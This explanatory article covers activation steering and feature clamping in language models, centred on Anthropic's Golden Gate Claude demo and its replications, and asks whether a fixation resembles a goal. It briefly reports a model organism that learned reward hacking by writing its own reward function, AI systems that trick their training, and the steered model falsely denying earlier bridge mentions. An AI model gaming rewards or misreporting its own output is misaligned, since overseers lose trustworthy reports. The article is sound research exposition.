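# Single-feature fixation in steered language models and what it shows about how goals form

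## Features, steering and the question about goals

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic put an altered version of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. Its answer to people who asked how to spend $10 was to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. The advice was fluent and fit the budget, but the question had nothing to do with San Francisco. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that appears when the model processes a mention or a picture of the bridge, and they held that pattern at a very high level throughout every conversation. As a result, most replies turned to the bridge, whatever the request.

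Does the bridge model have anything like a goal? Researchers in AI safety worry that training can give a network a goal its designers did not intend. Such networks are hard to study because it is rarely clear which goal, if any, a network has acquired. The cause of the bridge model's odd behaviour is known, because Anthropic's researchers introduced it themselves. If that behaviour resembles the pursuit of a wrong goal closely enough, the model could serve as a small-scale stand-in for those networks. Experiments on it could mislead if the resemblance is only superficial. Judging how close the resemblance is requires some detail about what the researchers changed.

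### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 steps, and at each step the input includes everything the model has already written.

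The numbers that the network computes along the way, between the input and the final probabilities, are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has its own long list of numbers, and this list passes through a stack of layers. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set out the standard arithmetic, which for one layer and one token comes to this:

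list after the layer = list before the layer + contribution of attention + contribution of the small network

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens as a weighted average, in which some tokens count for much more than others. The small network (a multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's list separately. The running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so a change that a researcher makes halfway through the layers remains available to every later layer unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

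### Features and sparse autoencoders

A list of several thousand numbers means little to a person reading it. The bridge demonstration assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. A direction specifies how much to change each number in the list relative to the others. For example, if the list is (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), moving five units along the direction gives (5, 0, 5). A feature is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and the distance along it indicates how strongly the concept is present.

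As the small example suggests, a feature usually spreads over many numbers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the bridge demonstration, compared a random subset of its features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The paper's approach also assumes superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than there are numbers in the list by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, a push along one direction can also move the model slightly along others.

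To find the directions, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder takes the activations for one token and computes an activity for every feature in the dictionary, setting any negative result to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from those activities alone:

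x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

The rebuilt list of activations (x̂) equals a fixed starting list (b) plus, for each of the F features in the dictionary, the feature's activity on this token (f) multiplied by its direction (d). Training penalizes both the squared difference between the rebuilt list and the original and the total activity of the features. The total penalty is lowest when the autoencoder describes each token with a few well-chosen features.

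The researchers applied this to the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

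After this training, people or other language models name the features by looking at the inputs on which each is most active. Nearly all the inputs that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature referred to the bridge, while similar bridges and other monuments also activated it more weakly. Because this evidence shows only when a feature is active, Templeton and colleagues turned to steering largely to test whether the feature also affects what the model writes.

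### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Steering changes a model's behavior by changing its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The simplest method adds a vector, a list of numbers of the same length as the activations. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, a 2025 paper on repetition, describes doing this with a sparse autoencoder's feature by multiplying the feature's direction by a chosen coefficient and adding the result to the activations. Researchers also often get a vector without a sparse autoencoder, by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference between the average activations.

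Clamping holds a feature at a fixed value instead. Templeton and colleagues split the activations into the part that the autoencoder can rebuild and the error that it cannot. In the rebuilt part they replaced the activity of one feature with a constant, then put the unchanged error back and let the later layers run on the result. They did this for every input and at every token. Since everything except the one feature cancels out, the effect on the activations is

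new activations = x + (c − f(x))·d

where c is the chosen constant and f(x) is the activity the feature would have had anyway. Clamping is therefore also an addition, but one whose size depends on the token. Suppose a feature's highest observed activity is 4 and a researcher clamps it at 40. On a token that has nothing to do with the concept, the activity is 0 and the clamp adds 40 units. On a token that names the concept outright, the activity is already 4 and the clamp adds 36. Plain addition of 40 units would have taken the second token to 44. At this strength the two methods differ by a tenth at most. With a clamp at 8, they would differ on the same token by half (8 against 12), so the choice of method matters more when the steering is gentle.

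Templeton and colleagues measured their clamps in multiples of a feature's highest observed activity and typically worked between −10 and 10. Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Values inside the normal range usually did little. The researchers suspected that this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while steering raises only one. This unit makes experiments hard to compare, because ten times a feature's maximum may be a small or a large change relative to the whole residual stream, depending on the model and the feature. That relative size indicates how far the model has been pushed from its ordinary operation.

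Researchers still dispute how well steering with sparse autoencoders works in general. On the AxBench benchmark, it did worse than a set of simple alternatives. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this result. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which feature the researcher picks. The bridge feature was well chosen, so a striking demonstration with it is little evidence of how the average feature would perform.

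### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

The more familiar ways to make a model talk about a bridge are to write an instruction into the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on suitable examples. Anthropic said explicitly that it had done neither. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods to ways of changing a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. Fine-tuning is also hard to reverse, whereas a steered model returns to its original state once the researcher stops changing the activations.

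Prompting adds tokens that later tokens draw information from through attention, while steering changes the activations of tokens that are already there. Neither the person who asked about $10 nor any hidden instruction had mentioned a bridge, so the model's input contained no reason for its answer. Inside the network, though, the two methods are less distinct. Zhu and Zhu proved that, for a single attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) with the surrounding context held fixed, a suitable change to one existing token can have exactly the same effect as an added prompt token. The proof requires a technical condition on the head's weights and does not extend to a whole model. In their experiments on four models and five tasks, steering only briefly at the start of a reply often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and sometimes a single token was enough.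 Part of the effect must therefore come from what the early change leaves behind, including the words the model has already written.

A clamp is cruder than a prompt in that it applies at every token, whether or not the model has just mentioned the bridge. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt affects some tokens strongly and others barely, and that popular steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. A model instructed to mention the bridge can do so once, where it fits, and then continue with the task.

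The contrast with fine-tuning also needs qualifying, because *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes that small changes to weights and small changes to activations are equivalent to a first approximation. Steering based on this result came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters. But the equivalence may fail for large changes, such as setting a feature to ten times its highest natural value, so it gives little reason to treat the bridge model as if somebody had trained it to talk about bridges. This matters for the question about goals because in the worrying cases a long training process made the unwanted behaviour part of the weights, and no such process favoured the bridge.

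### Fixations, goals and model organisms

A fixation is a strong pull toward one subject or phrase across unrelated requests, and it need not serve a goal. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about by different means as circumstances change. For example, a commuter whose goal is to reach the far side of the bay drives over the bridge on most days and takes the ferry when the bridge is closed. Someone who merely keeps bringing up the bridge in conversation has a fixation. The $10 answer could come from a pull toward the subject or from a tendency to get people across the bridge, and one reply isn't enough to tell which.

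An extreme fixation in a language model could be called "monomania", as a description of behaviour rather than a medical diagnosis, which the word once was. *Melancholia before the twentieth century* (Telles-Correia and Marques, 2015) traces the term to the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol (1772–1840), who proposed it for a partial insanity in which delusion is limited to one object or a few. The patient's intelligence could remain intact, according to King's College London's *Esquirol*. The diagnosis, whose boundaries were never clear, emerged in France in the 1820s and had disappeared from Paris hospitals by 1870 (Walsh, 2014, *The birth and death of a diagnosis*).

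In AI safety, a model organism is a model to which researchers deliberately give a known fault in order to study it. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast episode with a researcher at Anthropic, describes the aim as finding out how a fault arises and whether training can remove it. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the approach to the way biologists create a disease in laboratory mice. The post that made the case for this research, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, started from a lack of strong evidence about the most serious risks, such as AI systems that trick their own training process. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) adds a practical reason, which is that in naturally occurring cases the truth about the fault is often unknown and other influences are difficult to control. One of the organisms in that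 paper had learned five ways to gain reward without doing the task, including writing its own reward function. A steered model is useful as a model organism only where its fault resembles the naturally occurring one, just as a mouse's disease must resemble the human one.

The bridge model's behaviour is a steered fixation, and three other kinds of behaviour can look much like it. One is degenerate repetition, in which a model's output cycles through the same words or phrases and stops carrying meaning. Steering can also cause this. Templeton and colleagues found that at about a hundred times a feature's maximum, the model might repeat one token indefinitely. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports that steering at a constant strength often led to repeated words or wrong answers on mathematical problems.

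A fixation can also come from reward. Developers often train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the scoring favours a certain phrase or subject, the model may carry it over to requests where it does not belong. Its behaviour can closely resemble the bridge model's, but the fixation is in the weights, so it persists without steering.

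In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might be trained to return to its charging dock in houses where the dock is always beside the front door. In a house with the dock in the kitchen, it might still find its way around unfamiliar furniture and blocked passages, but go to the front door instead of the dock.

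## The Golden Gate Bridge model and its replications

The bridge feature comes from the largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They call it 34M/31164353 because it is feature number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Roughly 65% of those features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so were still far too many to inspect one by one, so the researchers mostly found the features they wanted by giving the model a phrase about a concept and checking which features responded most strongly.

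Feature 34M/31164353 was the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge". It was followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A single famous structure therefore activates several features, and the experiment raised only one of them.

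### What the bridge feature responds to

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the bridge feature represents the bridge or responds only to certain letters. They took roughly 1,000 cases in which the feature was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text fitted the feature's description. Texts that activated the feature strongly all fitted well, while those that activated it weakly fitted less reliably. The researchers also tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in brackets. In every language they tried, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary on text alone.

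The feature responds to both Russian sentences about the bridge and photographs of it, which share no text, so it must track something closer to the bridge itself than a particular string of letters. The researchers had no rigorous way to measure whether the feature is active every time the bridge comes up, and they described the Wikipedia test as a basic check.

### The bridge clamp and the transit clamp

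Under the tenfold clamp, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic illustrated this with the question "what is your physical form?", which Claude normally answers by saying it has none. The question does not mention bridges, so the feature would ordinarily have been inactive.

A companion experiment used a feature for transit infrastructure from the smallest dictionary. The feature responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The researchers clamped it at five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The steered model's answer was "Walk across the bridge", while the ordinary model's was simply to walk. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes this exchange in its critique of this line of research.

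The transit clamp left the advice intact and added a detail, whereas the bridge clamp changed what the model said about itself. The clamp strengths, five and ten times the features' maximums, don't necessarily explain this difference, because the two experiments also used different features, dictionaries and questions, and multiples of different features' maximums are not directly comparable.

### The public demo

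Anthropic put a version of the model online for 24 hours, which let many people try it. A request for a love story produced a tale about a car that could not wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison recorded the model's reply when he asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", justified by the bird's striking orange colour and beautiful suspension cables. When Willison asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the model produced numbered steps with a sensible quantity of chocolate chips and a low heat, but the cook was to melt the chocolate in seawater and pour it over the bridge. Both replies kept the form he had requested, but much of their content was about the bridge.

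UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes the same mixture in clinical terms. Its list of symptoms includes perseveration (returning to one topic after the conversation has moved on) alongside preserved grammar and fluency. The description is apt but is not a diagnosis, since the post presented the replies as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, a framing that invited symptoms of this kind.

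In *golden gate claude, round 1*, riceissa (2024), a user of the demo, recorded a longer conversation. Asked who it was, the model said it was Claude and had no physical form, but that the bridge particularly fascinated it. It then denied being obsessed and falsely claimed that its first message had not mentioned the bridge. The user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model mentioned "the iconic San Francisco bridge" in the same sentence in which it agreed to the rule. Asked how it was, it talked about low fog and the wind in the bay area. After several more rounds, it named the bridge outright, conceded that it had "failed miserably" and praised the view.

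The model kept breaking the rule even though it could restate it and admit to breaking it. It seems the model could not stop itself from mentioning the bridge, rather than using a strategy to bring it up, since a strategy would hardly require announcing each failure. The evidence is limited because the user's messages kept naming the bridge, and riceissa did not play the same game with an unsteered model, which might also have slipped. The model's claim to be Claude differs from its self-description in the paper. Anthropic's announcement did not state how strong the demo's clamp was, so a weaker clamp could explain the difference, as could the randomness in how models choose words.

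### The usable range of steering strength

Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, outside researchers have had to look for the effect in other models. One replication used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely studied open model with 32 layers, and targeted the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. The dictionary for layer 15 contained one feature that clearly matched the tower, and its highest observed activation was 4.77.

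In early trials, the effect of a given steering strength depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt was "Who are you?", adding 8 units of the feature made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and adding 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 units had no obvious effect and 11 produced a clear mention of the tower.

A systematic search then tried each strength on 50 requests. A second language model graded every reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades:

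overall score = 3 / (1/mention + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model cannot make up for gibberish by mentioning the tower often. The best steering strength was about half the typical size of the layer's activations, or about twice the feature's highest observed activity. Well below that level, the model behaved almost normally. Above it, even mentions of the tower became rarer, because the output broke down into patterns such as a repeated letter E. The change was sudden, and the range of good settings was narrow.

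These figures are hard to reconcile with Claude remaining fluent when its bridge feature was clamped to ten times its maximum. Typical activations in layer 15 of Llama had a size of roughly 15. Ten times the tower feature's maximum would be about 48, more than three times that size, and strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Perhaps the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with Claude's activations, or perhaps Claude tolerates larger disturbances. Templeton and colleagues did not report the clamp's size relative to Claude's activations, so the question remains open.

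In a larger test on 400 requests, the steered model's overall score averaged 0.44 at the best strength, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower in every reply. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 56% of the steered replies scored zero, meaning they failed completely on one or more of the three points.

Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount produced more mentions of the tower without reducing fluency. Making word choice less random and penalizing words already used reduced repetition. Steering eight tower features across four layers was only marginally better than steering one. The extra features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy. Either way, the result gives little support to Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that steering needs extreme values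 because it raises one feature without the features that usually accompany it.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the demo, tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. If the factor has the same units as in the original paper, the tenfold bridge clamp lies well outside it. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would also leave accuracy intact. The test therefore measures how much steering the model can tolerate, and other measurements are needed to determine whether the steering works.

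Anthropic's researchers made such measurements too, and found effects on traits they had not targeted. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the rate of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature for immigration changed it by about 4%. The inputs that activate a feature therefore do not reliably predict what steering it will do. This also applies to the bridge model. It clearly talked about the bridge, but the demo did not measure what else the clamp had changed.

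### Steering compared with prompting

The largest comparison, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on some instructions and tested the best one on others. Their overall score is a harmonic mean from 0 to 2, which the Eiffel Tower replication later adopted. Prompting averaged 0.894, and steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. Steering with the difference between average activations with and without the concept averaged 0.239. With every steering method, the models followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

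Wu and colleagues note that their result may understate what sparse autoencoders can do. The feature descriptions came from an automatic procedure that tends to capture individual words and miss broader ideas, so some features may have failed to express a concept because they never represented it. However, choosing features by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples did not improve the score (0.157), so features that detect a concept better do not necessarily produce it better. Wu and colleagues used addition in their main tests and found clamping less effective, contrary to the Eiffel Tower result. The models and concepts differ, so neither finding shows which method is better in general.

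The benchmark gives high scores to replies that do what the user asked and also bring in the concept. The pretzel recipe would score well on the concept but badly on the instruction, and its overall score could easily be zero. A low score can therefore mean that steering had no effect, that it destroyed the text, or that it produced the kind of fixation that made the demo famous.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports separate scores for coherence and relevance to the user's question. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of public figures, using vectors from contrasting prompts rather than features from a dictionary. As the steering strength rose, the target behaviour first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. On a scale of 0 to 100, coherence averaged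 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Steered models often abandoned the question and turned entirely to the steered behaviour. These averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths well above the best setting.

Steering worked much better for personality traits than for public figures. For traits, steering scored 90.8 on expression of the trait and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply specific knowledge that the context has not already activated. The bridge demo fits this conclusion only partly, because its replies contained specific details about fog, cables and orange paint. The demo's larger model and its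 use of a feature tied to one landmark may explain the difference, but Bas and Novak steered only one layer of one model and did not test dictionary features.

### Why the demo is weak evidence about other features

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and the three others they examined most closely because they were straightforward to interpret, and stated that the four were not meant to represent the whole dictionary. They also compared feature steering with simpler steering vectors, using seven cases in which feature steering had already succeeded. The simpler vectors matched it in two and failed in five. This selection favours the features because it excludes cases in which only the simpler vectors worked.

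Ronge and colleagues tested how far the basic results extend, using Llama 3.1 8B and a dictionary for each of its 32 layers. They reproduced the central effect by turning up a coffee feature from layer 18, which made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to cause chaotic output, and in late layers it often did little.

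Small changes in strength could also alter the subject in unexpected ways. A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strength 6, and began to damage the grammar at strength 8.

Some features did not represent the subject in their description. One that the automatic procedure had labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". Another, supposedly about wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison", because it depended on the surrounding phrase. A researcher who amplified either feature and saw drinks in the output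 could easily misjudge what had caused them.

Features with similar descriptions were also hard to tell apart. Layer 18 alone had five about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded to them. The results showed no pattern of features responding most to their own terms, as they should have if the descriptions marked real differences. Larger dictionaries can make the problem worse by splitting concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Which feature represents a subject therefore depends partly on the dictionary's size, and a fixation on the bridge might have looked different if a neighbouring feature had been steered.

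This critique relies on selected examples too. Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and found them easily, but they did not measure how often features fail. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern about using steering as a safety measure. That is reasonable, but a study of fixation needs only a few features that work, provided the researcher checks each one.

The evidence for steering does not rest on the bridge feature alone. Wu and colleagues tested hundreds of concepts, Anthropic tested 29 features, and Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours. Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features easier to interpret on average. This is weaker evidence that the bridge model is typical, because the steering studies found that steering often damages the answer, affects other traits or misses its target. They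 also measured how well steering controls a model, not how often a single feature can take over its conversation while leaving it fluent. The bridge model shows that this can happen, but it is unknown how many of the other 12 million features could do the same.

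## How one amplified feature comes to dominate a reply

Clamping one feature changes a single quantity inside the network, yet it brought the bridge into most of the model's replies. The change must first carry through the later layers and alter the probabilities of individual tokens. Once the model has written a word about the bridge, that word becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Researchers have measured the earlier steps fairly directly, but the role of the model's own words is still largely an inference.

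### From the push to the next token

Since later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, the push reaches the end of the network along with everything else. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the outcome in a form that comes to this:

token scores = W · normalize(h + m·v + R(m))

Here h is the list of activations at the steered layer, v is the steering vector and m is the steering strength. R(m) is everything the later layers add, including how their outputs change in response to the steering. The normalizing step rescales the whole list to a standard size, and W then converts it into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

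Because of the rescaling, a strong push weakens everything else in the list. Suppose the ordinary activations have a size of 15 and the push is at right angles to them. A push of size 8 makes the combined size 17, and rescaling to 15 leaves the ordinary content at 88% of its usual size. A push of 48 leaves it at only 30%. These are roughly the sizes from the Eiffel Tower replication, where 8 could work and 48 was far beyond the usable range. The later layers normalize their input, so they also receive a weakened version of the user's request. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the push grows without limit, the scores stop depending on the prompt. At an extreme strength, the likeliest next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for a "math" vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean".

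The later layers transform the push as well as carrying it forward. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced its route in three models that they steered toward or away from refusing requests. About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. The push acted mainly through the small networks and the information that attention passes between tokens, and much less through changes in which tokens attention draws from. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a vector that improves mathematical reasoning, which near the end of the network worked mostly through its layer's small network. Neither experiment involved steering toward a subject, so the route for a bridge feature could differ.

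At the end, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 3 to one token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by e³, or about 20, while adding 6 multiplies them by about 400. A moderate increase in score can therefore make a very unlikely word common. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of one token related to the subject can lower that of another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that most of these related tokens become more likely as steering gets stronger, reach a peak and then decline, while a few keep rising until they dominate. In the simplified network for which they proved this, unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than related ones. At intermediate strengths, the subject is therefore prominent and the vocabulary is still varied.

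They also tested open-ended text. They sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and had another model judge whether each reply contained the concept. As strength increased, the share of replies containing it mostly followed an S-shaped curve.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this curve. It treats a language model as if the model were estimating which concept governs the text it is continuing. Each concept starts with a prior probability. Steering changes that prior, while examples in the context provide evidence for or against the concept.

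The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds. The full equation is

log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The left side is the log-odds of concept c given the context x. On the right, m is the steering strength and a is the change in log-odds for each unit of it. The constant b gives the log-odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples in the context, γ sets how much weight they carry, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α is 0.5, for instance, four examples count only twice as much as one. A sigmoid function then turns the total into a probability:

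p(c|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log o(c|x)))

The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If a weighted sum of the activations gives the log-odds of a concept, and different concepts' directions are nearly at right angles, then moving the activations along one concept's direction raises its log-odds by the same amount whatever the input. The evidence term is based more on earlier experiments, which had found that language models gain less from each additional example, whereas an ideal reasoner would gain the same amount from every one.

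To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used sets of 1,000 statements, each associated with a persona. Some personas were harmless, such as people interested in science or music. They showed the model up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered as the persona would, then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. The answer matching the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so that a general tendency to agree would not be mistaken for adopting the persona. They repeated this at many steering strengths, using steering vectors derived from contrasting answers.

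For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas the model would not normally adopt, three with antisocial traits and two with nihilistic views. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas the model already leaned toward, such as those interested in science or music. It was 0.96 in a different task, where the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

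These results are strong for an equation with four constants, but the test was easier than it may look. The equation predicts probabilities averaged over 100 sets of examples, not individual answers. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lie between strengths used to fit the equation.

The equation shows why a gradual increase in steering can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an unsteered model has a 0.1% probability of mentioning the bridge at a given point in a reply. Steering that adds 3 to the log-odds raises them from −6.9 to −3.9, which makes the probability about 2%. If it adds 6, the probability is about 29%, and if it adds 9, about 89%. These three equal steps in log-odds raise the probability by about 2, 27 and 60 percentage points. A researcher who tried only the weakest setting could easily conclude that steering does not work.

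### How earlier mentions could lock the subject in

A model reads its own words the same way it reads the user's. If examples in the context count as evidence for a concept, the model's own mentions of the bridge could count too. This is an inference, because Bigelow and colleagues tested only examples they supplied themselves, not the model's own output.

The table continues the invented example. Its values are calculated with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, counting each mention as one example. Each entry is the probability of mentioning the bridge at the next opportunity.

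| Log-odds added by steering | No mentions yet | 1 mention | 4 mentions | 9 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| 6 | 29% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| 9 | 89% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Without steering, one stray mention changes almost nothing, and the conversation moves on. When steering adds 6, the first mention is likely to come soon, and it raises the chance of another above one half. The same amount of evidence matters more here because the push has already moved the model to the steep part of the curve. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the subject becomes more likely than not:

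N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With these constants, the turning point comes at about 48 mentions without steering, 15 when steering adds 3, and one when it adds 6. In their persona experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, Bigelow and colleagues predicted such turning points with a correlation of 0.97.

The example probably exaggerates the feedback. Everything in the prompts from those experiments supported the persona, but a reply about pretzels also mentions flour, salt and chocolate, which should count as evidence for an ordinary recipe. A passing mention may also carry less weight than a complete question and answer.

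Experiments on brief steering fit the idea that the model's own words matter. When Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a prompt, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and continued to refuse, although the steering had stopped before it wrote the second token. In other tests, brief steering at the start affected the format of the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The effect could have persisted through the words the model had already written, or through the altered activations of the steered tokens, which the model stores and uses when writing later tokens. Zhu and Zhu state that their experiments do not separate these two explanations.

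*VERS* (2026) suggests that stored activations carry little of steering's effect forward to later tokens. It steered a model's reasoning away from expressions of doubt, but only at paragraph breaks. It then compared the probabilities of the same text with and without steering, so differences in wording could not explain the results. Immediately after a steered break, token probabilities changed by a median factor of about 800. Elsewhere, where steering could act only through the stored activations of earlier tokens, they changed very little. If the same holds in Zhu and Zhu's models, the effect is more likely to persist through the words already written. However, the two experiments used different steering methods and targets. A more direct test would give a steered and an unsteered model the same opening text and compare how they continue.

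A fixation may not require steering every token. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to steer two models toward fear or sadness. Steering only about half the tokens, chosen mainly where the text was drifting away from the target emotion, kept 89% to 92% of the full effect. Their method assumes that emotional tone partly carries over from one token to the next. The result is consistent with this assumption but does not show whether the words or the stored activations carry the tone.

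In longer conversations, the influence of earlier text can also make replies worse. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes 20-turn conversations in which the follow-up questions did not name the steered subject. With a standard steering vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the subject fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With an instruction in the prompt, the share fell only from 91% to 71%. The paper's own steering method had overtaken prompting by the last turn, so steering does not always lead to this collapse.

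### What the belief account leaves out

Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested two-way choices, in which a concept competes with its absence. In open text, a model can combine the concept with the task, as the bridge model did when it included the bridge in a pretzel recipe. The equation could describe how often the bridge comes up, but it has no term for how the model combines it with the task. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found S-shaped curves in open text, which suggests that the account extends some way beyond yes-or-no answers. They also found exceptions, in which a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the text degenerated before the concept could become more common.

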